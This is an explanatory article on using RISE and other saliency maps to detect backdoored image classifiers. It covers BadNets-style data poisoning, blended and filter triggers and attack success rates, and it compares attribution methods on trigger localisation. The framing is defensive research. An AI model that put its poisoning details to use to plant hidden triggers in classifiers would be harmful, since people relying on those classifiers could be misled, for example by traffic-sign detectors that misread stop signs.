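# Using RISE and other saliency maps to spot poisoned image classifiers

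## Poisoned image classifiers and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tench" (a freshwater fish). Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are millions of internal numbers, until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. Anyone who can tamper with that collection can therefore change what the classifier does.

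A *poisoned classifier* is one that someone has deliberately tampered with so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the picture. Otherwise, it behaves like a *clean classifier*, one trained without tampering. The pattern is the *trigger*, and the chosen answer is the *target class*. Images that contain the trigger are *triggered images*, and all others are *ordinary images*. Much of the literature uses "backdoored" or "trojaned" instead of "poisoned."

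A *saliency map* scores each part of an image by its importance to one of a classifier's outputs, and is usually drawn as a heatmap over the image. Such a map could reveal the trigger that a poisoned classifier responds to. For example, if a sticker in the corner makes the classifier call a tractor a fish, the map for "fish" should highlight the sticker. How well this works depends on the kind of trigger and on whether the inspector has an image that contains it.

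### How tampered data plants a trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic method for poisoning an image classifier. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, labels the copies with the target class, and puts them into the training set. A network makes fewer errors on this set if it outputs the target class whenever the trigger is present, so the training algorithm adjusts the weights to produce that behavior, as it would for any other regularity in the data. In the simplest demonstration, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of an original digit and a different target digit, and each time the poisoned network output the target digit for more than 99.9% of the images with the trigger.

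Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the stamping of a trigger onto an image as

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x is the original image, x' is the triggered image, and Δ is an image containing the trigger pattern. The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. The triggered image takes its pixels from Δ where M is 1 and keeps the original pixels where M is 0.

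One example is a classifier that answers "tench" for any photo with a yellow square in the bottom right corner. If the square is 40 pixels wide and the photo is 224 pixels wide, the mask M is 1 on 1,600 of the 50,176 pixels and 0 on the rest, so about 97% of the photo does not change. When the square is added to a photo of a harvester in a field, the classifier answers "tench". One saliency map for that answer highlighted the hay instead of the square, which shows that saliency maps can miss triggers.

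The usual measure of a backdoor's success is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the target class. It can be very high even with very little tampering. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recogniser whose training set held around 600,000 images. They added 57 images of faces with a pair of purple sunglasses pasted on and achieved a success rate above 90%, counting only answers with a probability over 0.85. Their attacker knew neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data, so one dishonest person on a data-collection team could carry out the attack.

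A careful curator might still notice 57 faces labeled with the wrong name, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that leave every label correct, and others that edit the weights of a finished model without touching the data.

### Why ordinary testing misses the poisoning

The standard check on a new classifier is its accuracy on test images not used in training. These ordinary images do not contain the trigger, so they do not activate the planted behaviour, and the test does not detect it.

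Gu and colleagues poisoned three copies of a detector for American traffic signs, training each to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a trigger the size of a Post-it note. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. All three networks misclassified more than 90% of the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images, the clean network averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the poisoned ones 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the poisoned network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

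Poisoning sometimes lowers accuracy noticeably. In the copy with the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which someone comparing the two networks class by class could well have spotted. When Lin and colleagues planted single triggers in AlexNet, an early image network, accuracy dropped from 56.5% to between 42% and 50%. But in VGG-16, another standard network, the drop was only two or three percentage points, and the six poisoned models in *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) lost at most one. A drop is also useful only to an inspector who knows what a clean classifier of the same design would have scored, and careless training would explain it just as well.

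The obvious alternative is to check the training data, but often nobody outside the supplier can do that. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a multi-year US intelligence research programme on poisoned models. It explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or open repositories and have little or no view of the data behind them.

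### What a saliency map explains

A saliency map explains one output for one image. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* defines a saliency method as one that returns p relevance scores for a chosen class c, given an image with p pixels and a classifier with C classes. The map therefore depends on the class chosen. The stamped photo of the harvester has one map for "tench" and another for "harvester", and we should expect only the "tench" map to mark the yellow square.

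If an inspector has only ordinary images, the map for the answer "harvester" on an unstamped photo explains a computation that the trigger did not affect. The inspector could compute the map for the target class instead, but does not know which class that is, and a classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard photo collection, has 1,000 classes.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sorts recent methods into two broad families. *Gradient methods* compute importance from the model's internal derivatives, which measure how fast the score for a class would change as each pixel changes, so they need the model's weights. *Perturbation methods* hide or alter parts of the image and record what happens to the output, which works even on a model that the inspector can only query. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a perturbation method that hides random parts of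 the image.

Two methods can give quite different maps for the same image and class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace this to choices that users rarely see, such as what a method substitutes for the parts it removes. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With a normal classifier, nobody can tell which map is right, because nobody knows what the network relied on. *Saliency Maps* calls this the big issue with all of these methods.

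Poisoned classifiers partly solve this problem. The experimenter planted the trigger and so knows M, and can check whether the map highlights the pixels where M is 1. Much of the evidence on maps and poisoning therefore comes from people who mainly wanted to test the maps.

### Three questions an inspector might ask

An inspector may want to know where the trigger is in an image (*trigger localisation*), whether a given image contains a trigger, or whether the classifier is poisoned (*model-level detection*). Studies of saliency maps sometimes conflate these questions, although answering each one requires different materials.

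| Question | Images | Access to the classifier | Clean models to compare with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the trigger in this image? | The triggered image | Queries for perturbation methods, weights for gradient methods | None |
| Is this image triggered? | The suspect image, plus ordinary images as a standard | The same | Useful |
| Is this classifier poisoned? | Usually ordinary images only | The same | Usually necessary |

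Trigger localisation requires an image that contains the trigger and that the classifier mislabels because of it. If the classifier still labels the image "harvester" with the square in place, a saliency map for that label won't reveal the trigger. Lin and colleagues therefore made their maps only from stamped images that the classifier mislabelled. Outside the laboratory, such an image would most likely come from an incident, such as a car's record of a stop sign that its software classified as a speed limit sign. An inspector who already knows the trigger doesn't need a map, because pasting the trigger onto a hundred ordinary photos and counting how many are mislabelled would show whether the classifier is poisoned.

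Asking whether an image is triggered makes sense for a classifier in daily use, which keeps receiving new images, a few of which may come from the attacker. The inspector then needs to know roughly what maps of ordinary images look like. Having a trusted set of ordinary images is a standard assumption in research on defences, according to *SoK*, a review of 183 papers by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025). Denain and Steinhardt also test whether maps single out the inputs on which a model misbehaves. They call this localisation, though it means locating the image rather than a region inside it.

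Of these tasks, model-level detection gives the inspector the least to work with, usually a model file and no triggered images. *image-classification-aug2020*, a public test set from the US standards institute NIST, reproduces this situation with 1,104 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned and all over 99% accurate. Each comes with 10 to 20 example images per class. The classifiers are labelled, so developers can use them to build detectors before testing on 144 more models whose status they don't know.

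Denain and Steinhardt work with fewer models. They trained 12 clean networks of the same design, differing only in their random starting point, to serve as *reference models*. They then made maps of the same 50 ordinary images with the suspect model and the reference models, and counted the suspect as detected if its maps were further from the reference maps than any clean model's were. The test is sensible but awkward for the people who most need it, since a company that buys a classifier because it cannot train one is unlikely to have a dozen clean models for comparison.

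Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a tool that relies on a dataset can only show how a model treats the features in that dataset, so it cannot uncover a trigger that no image contains. They add that if the inspector does have images with the trigger, looking at how the network handles them may work as well as any saliency map. The first point is convincing about finding the trigger itself, but it does not quite rule out detecting that a model has been poisoned. Poisoning changes the model's weights, which could leave traces in the saliency maps of ordinary images, though experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

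Classifiers can also be checked for poisoning without saliency maps. Reese and colleagues report that the main strategies in their programme were statistical analysis of the weights, which needs no images, and working backwards from the model to find a pattern that triggers the planted behaviour.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a local patch. In the stamping formula, M is 1 on a small region and 0 elsewhere, so a saliency map has a definite region to highlight. Casper and colleagues used patches 64 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, about 8% of the area, including a smiley emoji and a green star. They poisoned one training image in every 3,000 for each patch and reached success rates of 92% to 98%. Some of these triggers worked on any photo, while others worked only on one class. The green star, for example, made the classifier label wallets as orangutans and was meant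 to have no effect on other images. An inspector who tests a suspected patch by pasting it onto random photos may therefore miss a trigger that works only on one class.

Natural objects can also serve as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects. An attacker may not need to take new photographs, because *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) found that public image collections already contain enough pictures of suitable objects, and only the labels need changing. Casper and colleagues did the same with forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts. Their classifier labeled photos containing a fork "cicada" only 31% of the time, and none of the four triggers worked more than 43% of the time. For most photos with a fork, a saliency map would therefore be explaining a label other than "cicada".

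A natural object used as a trigger occupies a place in the image, so a saliency map can point to it, but it is less clear what the inspector should conclude. A bright spot on a yellow square in the corner looks wrong to anyone, whereas a bright spot on a fork looks wrong only to someone who notices that the classifier's answer was "cicada". Clean classifiers also learn shortcuts of this kind. Reese and colleagues give the example of cows and grassy backgrounds, and call such accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans. A map that marks the grass would show that the network relies on it, but not whether anyone intended that.

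Triggers that cover the whole image are a different matter. Chen and colleagues mixed a faint Hello Kitty picture, or a sheet of random noise, into the entire photo:

x' = (1 − α)·x + α·k

where k is the added picture and α is its strength. This is the stamping formula with M equal to α at every pixel. The attacker can keep α low in the training images, where a person might look, and raise it later to make the attack more reliable. Half of the trigger types in the NIST collection are photo filters of the kind found on Instagram, which recolour the whole scene. Filters do not fit the stamping formula at all, because there is no fixed pattern Δ; each new pixel depends on the old one. Other attacks bend the image slightly, so that the trigger is a distortion and adds no picture of its own.

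In all of these cases, the trigger is spread over the whole image. A saliency map that spread its scores evenly would be correct but useless, and one with a bright spot would be misleading. Maps of filtered or blended images might still differ in some general way from maps of ordinary ones, so they could help show whether an image is triggered or a model is poisoned, but not where the trigger is. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) says that its technique for rebuilding patch triggers with human help also does not carry over directly to filters, warps, blends or reflections. Abad and colleagues found that most published defences had been tested only against simple, visible patches, which are the triggers that suit saliency maps best.

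## How RISE makes a saliency map

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains a classifier's answer by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the probability of that answer each time. Parts that tend to be visible when the probability is high get high scores. Researchers later used RISE in an experiment in which people tried to spot poisoned classifiers.

### The procedure

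With the original settings and a photo 224 pixels wide and high, RISE works as follows.

1. Take a grid of 7×7 cells and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which fills in intermediate values so that visible areas fade into hidden ones.
3. Cut a 224×224 window out of the result at a random position, which shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction. This is the mask.
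4. Multiply the photo by the mask, pixel by pixel, run the classifier on the product, and note the probability of the class of interest.
5. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the probability it produced.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for using large cells instead of single pixels. First, networks can react strongly to slight changes in pixel values, so switching individual pixels on and off could make the output vary erratically. Second, there would be 2^50,176 possible masks, compared with 2^49 for the grid, so a sample of a few thousand would give a much worse estimate. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges in the masked photo, and the random shift keeps the cell borders from always falling in the same places.

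In the formulas, I is the image, M is a random mask (a different thing from the trigger mask M in the stamping formula), ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel, and f is the probability of the class of interest. The importance of a pixel λ is

S(λ) = E[ f(I⊙M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

This is the average probability over all masks that leave λ visible. As a sum over every possible mask m, it becomes

S(λ) = (1 / E[M(λ)]) · Σ_m f(I⊙m) · m(λ) · P[M = m]

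The factor m(λ) is 1 for masks that show the pixel and 0 for the rest, so masks that hide it drop out. Dividing by E[M(λ)], the chance that the pixel is visible, turns what remains into an average. Even without the random shifts there are about 563 trillion masks, so RISE draws N of them at random and uses the estimate

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M]·N)) · Σ_i f(I⊙M_i) · M_i(λ)

With 8,000 masks and half of the cells visible, about 4,000 masks show any given pixel, and the divisor is 4,000.

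*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove parts of the input and how they summarise the effect. It labels RISE's summary "mean when included". A part of the image that has no effect therefore still gets the average probability, so a score of 0.5 means nothing until it is compared with other scores in the same map.

### A worked example

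This example uses the poisoned classifier that predicts "tench" whenever an image contains a yellow square, and it simplifies RISE a little by giving the cells hard edges and fixed positions. Suppose the probability of "tench" is 0.9 if the whole trigger is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

If the trigger fills one cell, every mask that shows this cell shows the whole trigger, so the cell scores 0.9. When any other cell is visible, the trigger is visible only half the time, so that cell scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The map has one bright cell on an even background, which is what an inspector would want.

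If the trigger instead covers four cells and the classifier needs all of them, the trigger cells stand out much less. Among the masks that show a given trigger cell, one in eight also shows the other three, so the cell scores 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.20. Among the masks that show a given background cell, one in 16 shows the whole trigger, so the cell scores 0.15. The classifier depends on the trigger just as much as before, but the gap between the trigger and background scores has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.05.

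In general, if the trigger covers k cells and each cell is visible with probability p, the gap is 0.8·p^(k−1)·(1−p), which shrinks quickly as k grows. The opposite problem arises when the image contains several copies of the trigger and any one is enough. Hiding one copy then makes little difference, because another is usually visible.

| Trigger | Score of a trigger cell | Score elsewhere | Gap |
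| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cell | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Four cells, all needed | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Nine cells, all needed | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| Four one-cell copies, any one enough | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.050 |

Changing p helps, but the two problems call for opposite changes. When the classifier needs all four cells, showing 75% of the image raises the gap from 0.05 to 0.08. When any one of four copies is enough, showing only 10% raises it from 0.05 to 0.52, but the same setting would leave a gap below 0.001 for the trigger that needs all four cells. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether to raise or lower p.

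Occlusion, which hides one region at a time, would do much better than RISE when the classifier needs every cell, because covering any one of them drops the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Occlusion would find nothing if there were four spare copies.

The all-or-nothing trigger is a simplification. A real classifier probably also responds to part of a trigger, with the probability rising as more of the trigger is visible. Most real patches would then fall between the one-cell case and the cases where every cell is necessary.

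### Cell size and trigger size

The cells are nominally 32 pixels wide, so each covers about 2% of the photo. Stretching seven cells over 256 pixels makes each nearly 37 pixels wide, but the difference hardly matters here. The 40-pixel yellow square from the earlier example overlaps between four and nine cells, depending on the random shift. The 64-pixel patches that Casper and colleagues planted overlap nine cells in nearly every position. If their classifiers needed the whole patch to be visible, the patch would barely show up in RISE's saliency map.

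A trigger much smaller than a cell causes a milder problem. A patch 8 pixels wide lies inside a single cell for most shifts, so the map still highlights it, but the bright spot is far larger than the patch. A pixel 16 pixels to the side of a tiny trigger shares a cell with it about half of the time and, with the numbers above, scores about 0.7, halfway between the trigger and the background. The map would show the inspector which corner to look at, but the inspector would have to find the trigger there by eye.

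Smaller cells would sharpen the map. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) lists RISE's three settings as the number of masks, the share of visible cells and the density of the grid, and notes that small cells tend to give more precise maps when an image contains several objects of the same class. But halving the cell width makes the yellow square overlap at least nine cells, which weakens the signal if the classifier needs most of the square. It is probably best to try several grids and check whether the same spot keeps turning up.

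In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) tried different grids on photos of dogs. Finer grids gave more distinct peaks on the individual animals. But they found no sign that the best grid depended on the size of the object, so there is no simple rule for picking one.

### Cost and noise

RISE runs the classifier once for each mask. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper standard network, and chose these numbers by trial. They call the method computationally heavy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also describes it as heavy, and for that reason classes RISE as a research-level tool in its field.

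RISE's running time looks manageable for ordinary photos. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) timed 13 saliency methods on one graphics processor, averaging over eight networks. RISE took 0.67 seconds per map. Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps using their gradients, took 0.03 seconds, and occlusion took 11 seconds. At that rate, RISE would take about 20 hours to make 100 maps for each of the 1,104 classifiers in the NIST collection. Using more masks would take proportionally longer.

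RISE estimates its scores from a random sample of masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues admit that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a photo differ in size. Their failure cases include maps that mark the right features but also show specks of importance all over the background.

In the worked example, with 8,000 masks and a one-cell trigger, chance moves the score of a background cell by about 0.008 (one standard deviation), far less than the 0.40 gap between trigger and background cells. With a nine-cell trigger that the classifier needs in full, the noise is about 0.0013 and the gap 0.0016, so the trigger would not stand out. Halving the noise takes four times as many masks.

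Brunke and colleagues measured the noise on real photos. They made three maps of each image with independent sets of 32,768 masks, four times the original number for ResNet50. The maps agreed for only 389 of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photos. They chose the threshold for agreement themselves, from the peak of the histogram of distances between maps, so the exact count shouldn't carry much weight. Still, the result is surprising because the original paper reports tiny differences between three runs. The discrepancy is probably because the original figures are averages over whole datasets. An average over thousands of photos can be stable even when the individual maps are not, which matters because an inspector may have only one photo.

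One of the photos that failed shows several goldfish. Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half of the image visible, at least one fish is nearly always in view, so every mask gets a similarly high probability. The maps did agree when each mask showed only 10% of the image. The goldfish photo is an example of the "any one enough" row of the table. A single patch in a corner should be easier, because the probability of the target class depends heavily on whether the patch is visible.

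The colour that replaces the hidden parts also affects the map. RISE multiplies the image by the mask after the standard preprocessing, which for these networks subtracts the average colour of the training photos. Brunke and colleagues point out that a hidden pixel therefore takes on that average colour, a dull grey, rather than black. When they tried other fills, including black, white and a blurred copy of the photo, some maps changed a good deal. One fill made the map highlight a bird's left wing, and another its feet. A grey fill would work badly for locating a grey trigger, because masking the trigger would hardly change its pixels.

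A photo with half of its area greyed out looks unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output for it may be unreliable. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes a variant, RISE+, that also weights each mask by how normal the masked image looks. RISE+ might work less well on a poisoned classifier if the trigger itself makes an image look abnormal, because it would then give less weight to the masks that leave the trigger visible.

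### Images without the trigger, and the choice of class

Without the yellow square in the photo, the trigger is absent under every mask, so the probability of "tench" is always 0.1 and the exact map is flat at 0.1. More masks or smaller cells would not help.

But the map the inspector sees would not look flat. Suppose one cell happens to be visible in 4,050 of the 8,000 masks instead of 4,000. The estimate still divides by 4,000, so the cell scores 0.10125 and its neighbours perhaps 0.099. Heatmap software commonly stretches the scores to fill the whole colour scale, as Brunke and colleagues did, which turns these chance differences into vivid hot and cold spots. The inspector should therefore look at the numbers before the colours. A real classifier's map would also show some genuine structure, because patches of the photo that look faintly fish-like raise the probability slightly, but none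 of these patches would be the trigger.

The map depends on the chosen class, even when the trigger is present. Petsiuk and colleagues show this dependence on class with a photo of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" marked the white sheep, and the map for "cow" marked a black one. In the photo with the yellow square, the map for "harvester" should have a dark spot at the square, because the probability of "harvester" falls whenever the square is visible. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a one-cell trigger scores 0.1 and the rest of the image scores 0.5.

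An inspector who doesn't know the target class can make a map for every class. Each run of the classifier returns probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so one set of masked images yields 1,000 maps with only some extra averaging. But an ordinary image doesn't contain the trigger, so none of its maps will show it.

### How the original paper tested RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on standard networks and ordinary photos, but not on poisoned models. Their results show how well the maps explained normal classifiers in 2018, and are only indirect evidence of how well the maps might find triggers.

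They introduced two measures that remain in wide use. *Deletion* removes pixels from the photo in order of importance, starting with the highest score on the map, and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is right, the probability collapses early. *Insertion* starts from a blurred copy of the photo and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both as averages over the n steps:

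deletion = (1/n) · Σ_k f(photo without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/n) · Σ_k f(blank or blurred photo with the top k pixels restored)

A good saliency map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Insertion uses a blurred canvas to reduce the risk that the restored region's shape will mislead the classifier. For example, restoring an oval region on a plain canvas could make the classifier predict a balloon. Deletion uses a different fill because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

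The photo with the yellow square shows why both measures are necessary. With the all-or-nothing classifier, a map that ranks the 1,600 trigger pixels first scores about 0.10 on deletion and about 0.87 on insertion, both close to the best possible. A map that ranks one trigger pixel first and the rest of the trigger last also scores 0.10 on deletion, because losing a single pixel breaks the trigger, but it scores only about 0.10 on insertion.

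On ImageNet, RISE had the best scores on both measures for both networks. The other methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one image, and the sliding window, which is a form of occlusion.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
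| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The margins are modest, and the choice of fill can affect them. Brunke and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM on single photos, using a measure equivalent to deletion, and found that for some photos, changing the fill changed which method scored better. Individual examples don't overturn an average over a whole dataset, but they make a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 hard to trust.

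The third measure, the *pointing game*, is how often the highest point on the map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, averaged over the object classes. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photos, RISE scored 87.33% with VGG16, and the next best method scored 80.00%. With ResNet50 it scored 88.94%, slightly below the 90.60% of CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. On the harder MSCOCO photos, RISE again came first with VGG16 (50.71%) but third with ResNet50 (55.58%, against 58.4% for CAM). Unlike RISE, the other methods in this test all needed access to the inside of the network.

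Petsiuk and colleagues themselves had doubts about the pointing game. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that marks the road is correct, but the game counts it as a miss. A poisoned classifier is an extreme case, because the correct map for "tench" marks the yellow square, which lies outside any box around the harvester. Drawing the box around the trigger makes the game a fair test of trigger localisation. It also makes the game much harder, since a random point would hit a 40-pixel square only 3% of the time.

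### Newer comparisons

RISE no longer leads the field on these measures. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, tested it on ResNet-101 with photos that the network classified correctly. RISE scored 0.622 on insertion and 0.248 on deletion, clearly better than a plain gradient map (0.466 and 0.375). A greedy search, which reveals whichever region raises the probability most, then the next, and so on, scored 0.841 and 0.130. (The 2018 scores come from a different network and set-up, so the two sets are not comparable.)

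The search's lead comes partly from the choice of measure, because it picks regions by almost exactly the quantity that insertion then scores. The lead does not come from extra computation, since the search used about 4,080 runs of the classifier per image, roughly as many as RISE uses on VGG16. The search could also fail on a trigger that the classifier needs in full. No single piece of such a trigger raises the probability, so the first steps would have no basis for choosing a region. Gu, Wang and colleagues recognise this weakness in one-step scores, and their method tests whole sets of regions at once.

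Nishankar and colleagues found RISE rather weak at the pointing game. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.82, against 0.98 for Grad-CAM, 0.95 for occlusion and 0.94 for LIME. The boxes in their photos cover 59% of the image on average, so even a random point scores about 0.6. RISE did comparatively better on some newer designs. On one version of EfficientViT, a transformer network with a simplified attention mechanism, RISE scored 0.78 while Grad-CAM scored 0.55, which is below chance. This fits with the fact that RISE doesn't use the network's internals, and it would matter to an inspector who receives models of unknown design.

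RISE also had the best average rank for stability, meaning that its maps changed little when the photo changed slightly. The apparent conflict with Brunke and colleagues may come from differences between the two tests. Nishankar and colleagues fixed the random seed, and if they used the same masks for both versions of a photo, their test would not detect sampling noise. RISE also produced by far the most diffuse maps of the methods they ran on ResNet-50, and a nearly uniform map has little room to change.

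Transformer Input Sampling adapts the idea behind RISE to transformers. It removes random subsets of the small image patches that a transformer takes as input, whereas RISE would grey them out. In tests by Schinagl and colleagues on one transformer, it had the best insertion and deletion scores of the eight existing methods (0.638 and 0.142, against 0.498 and 0.286 for Grad-CAM). Removing patches also avoids having to choose a colour to replace them.

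## Which saliency methods find a trigger that is in the image

If the inspector has a triggered image, a saliency map for the target class should mark the trigger. Two studies measured how often this happens by planting patch triggers in classifiers and comparing the maps with the patches' known positions. Lin and colleagues tested seven methods on 36 poisoned classifiers, and Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on two. Many maps missed the patch or marked only part of it, and the methods that worked best differed between the two studies. Neither study included RISE, so any estimate of its performance has to come from similar methods.

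### How the other methods work

*Plain gradients*, which Lin and colleagues call backpropagation, score each pixel by how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in it:

S_i = |∂f_c / ∂x_i|

Here f_c is the output for class c and x_i is the value of pixel i. A patch that controls the answer should contain pixels with high scores. But if the trigger has already pushed the output for "tench" close to 100%, a tiny change to a pixel may hardly affect it, so the trigger's pixels may get low scores. The maps also tend to be speckled.

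*Guided backpropagation* also computes gradients backwards through the network's layers, but it sets negative signals to zero at each layer, which gives much cleaner maps. A small patch should appear with a crisp outline, but other objects in the photo may too, because the method tends to reproduce strong edges whatever class it is explaining.

*Grad-CAM* uses the feature maps A^k in the network's last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern:

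S = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A^k)

The weight w_k is the gradient of f_c with respect to A^k, averaged over the grid. In ResNet-50 the grid has 7×7 cells, so each cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels of the photo, as in RISE. Grad-CAM should therefore find the right corner but show a small patch as a large blob.

*Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps pixel by pixel. Grad-CAM locates the region and guided backpropagation adds fine detail, which should suit a small patch well. But if Grad-CAM doesn't highlight the patch, the combined map won't either.

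*Integrated gradients* add up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image x', usually all zeros, to the actual image x:

S_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ ∂f_c(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The scores sum to the difference in output between the two images. A trigger that causes most of the rise in the "tench" output should therefore get a large share of the total, even if tiny changes at the end of the path barely affect the output. But a pixel with the same value as the reference always scores zero, so the method cannot detect a patch of the reference colour.

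*Occlusion* slides a grey square across the photo and records how far the probability drops at each position. It should work well if the square is about as large as the patch. If the square is much smaller, enough of the trigger may stay visible that the classifier still predicts "tench".

*Feature ablation* divides the photo into fixed groups of pixels, usually the squares of a grid, and replaces one group at a time. It is like occlusion, except that the groups don't overlap, so the result depends on whether the patch lines up with the grid.

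*LIME* divides the photo into segments of similar colour, hides random sets of segments, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs:

f_c ≈ b + Σ_j β_j · z_j

where z_j is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient β_j is the segment's score. A patch of a single colour will often form its own segment, and LIME can then mark its exact outline. A patch with several colours may end up spread over several segments, some of which may extend into the background.

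### Scoring a map against a known patch

Lin and colleagues poisoned three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of their 36 models had a single target class and a grey-scale square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, and it was either always in the bottom right corner or in a random position. The other 18 models each had eight triggers with eight different target classes, and the triggers differed in colour, texture or shape. (The paper puts the size of these triggers at 60 pixels in one passage and 20 in another.)

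For each model, the researchers started with 100 ImageNet photos and kept those that the model classified correctly without the trigger and misclassified with it. They then ran an edge detector on each saliency map and drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges. They used three measures to compare this detected box, B', with the box around the true trigger, B.

*Intersection over union* (IOU) is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

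IOU = area(B ∩ B') / area(B ∪ B')

Intersection over union (IOU) ranges from 0 to 1 and is fairly strict. If the detected box is the right size for a 40-pixel square but lies 10 pixels too far left and 10 too high, the IOU is only 0.39.

The *recovering rate* measures whether the box contains what caused the error. The experimenter replaces the pixels inside the detected box with those of the original photo and counts how many images the model then classifies correctly. The *recovering difference* is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair:

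RD = (1/N) · Σ_i ‖x_i − x̂_i‖₀ / ‖x_i‖₀

Here x_i is the original photo, x̂_i is the repaired one, and ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero values. Lower scores are better.

Neither repair measure penalises a box for being too big. A box around the entire photo would restore the original completely, giving perfect scores of 100% for recovering rate and 0 for recovering difference, but its IOU with a 40-pixel square would be 0.03. A method that scores well on recovering rate and badly on IOU may be drawing large boxes.

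The recovering difference also depends on trigger size. A method that missed the trigger entirely would score about 0.008 for a 20-pixel square and 0.072 for a 60-pixel one. Lin and colleagues found that the scores rose with trigger size and concluded that the methods perform poorly on large triggers. Some of that rise comes from how the score is calculated, so the other two measures are better evidence.

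### Results on the 36 poisoned models

No method won on every network. The table averages the published scores over the 18 models of each kind.

| Method | One target: IOU | One target: recovering rate | Eight targets: IOU | Eight targets: recovering rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 0.46 | 74% | 0.42 | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% | 0.29 | 68% |
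| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% | 0.44 | 82% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% | 0.34 | 97% |

LIME had the highest recovering rate on eight of the 18 single-target models (including one tie) and on 14 of the 18 models with eight targets (including five ties). The paper says LIME's recovering rate is 100% for almost all models with eight targets, but its table shows this for ten of the 18. The abstract goes further, calling LIME the only method that can uncover the entire trigger.

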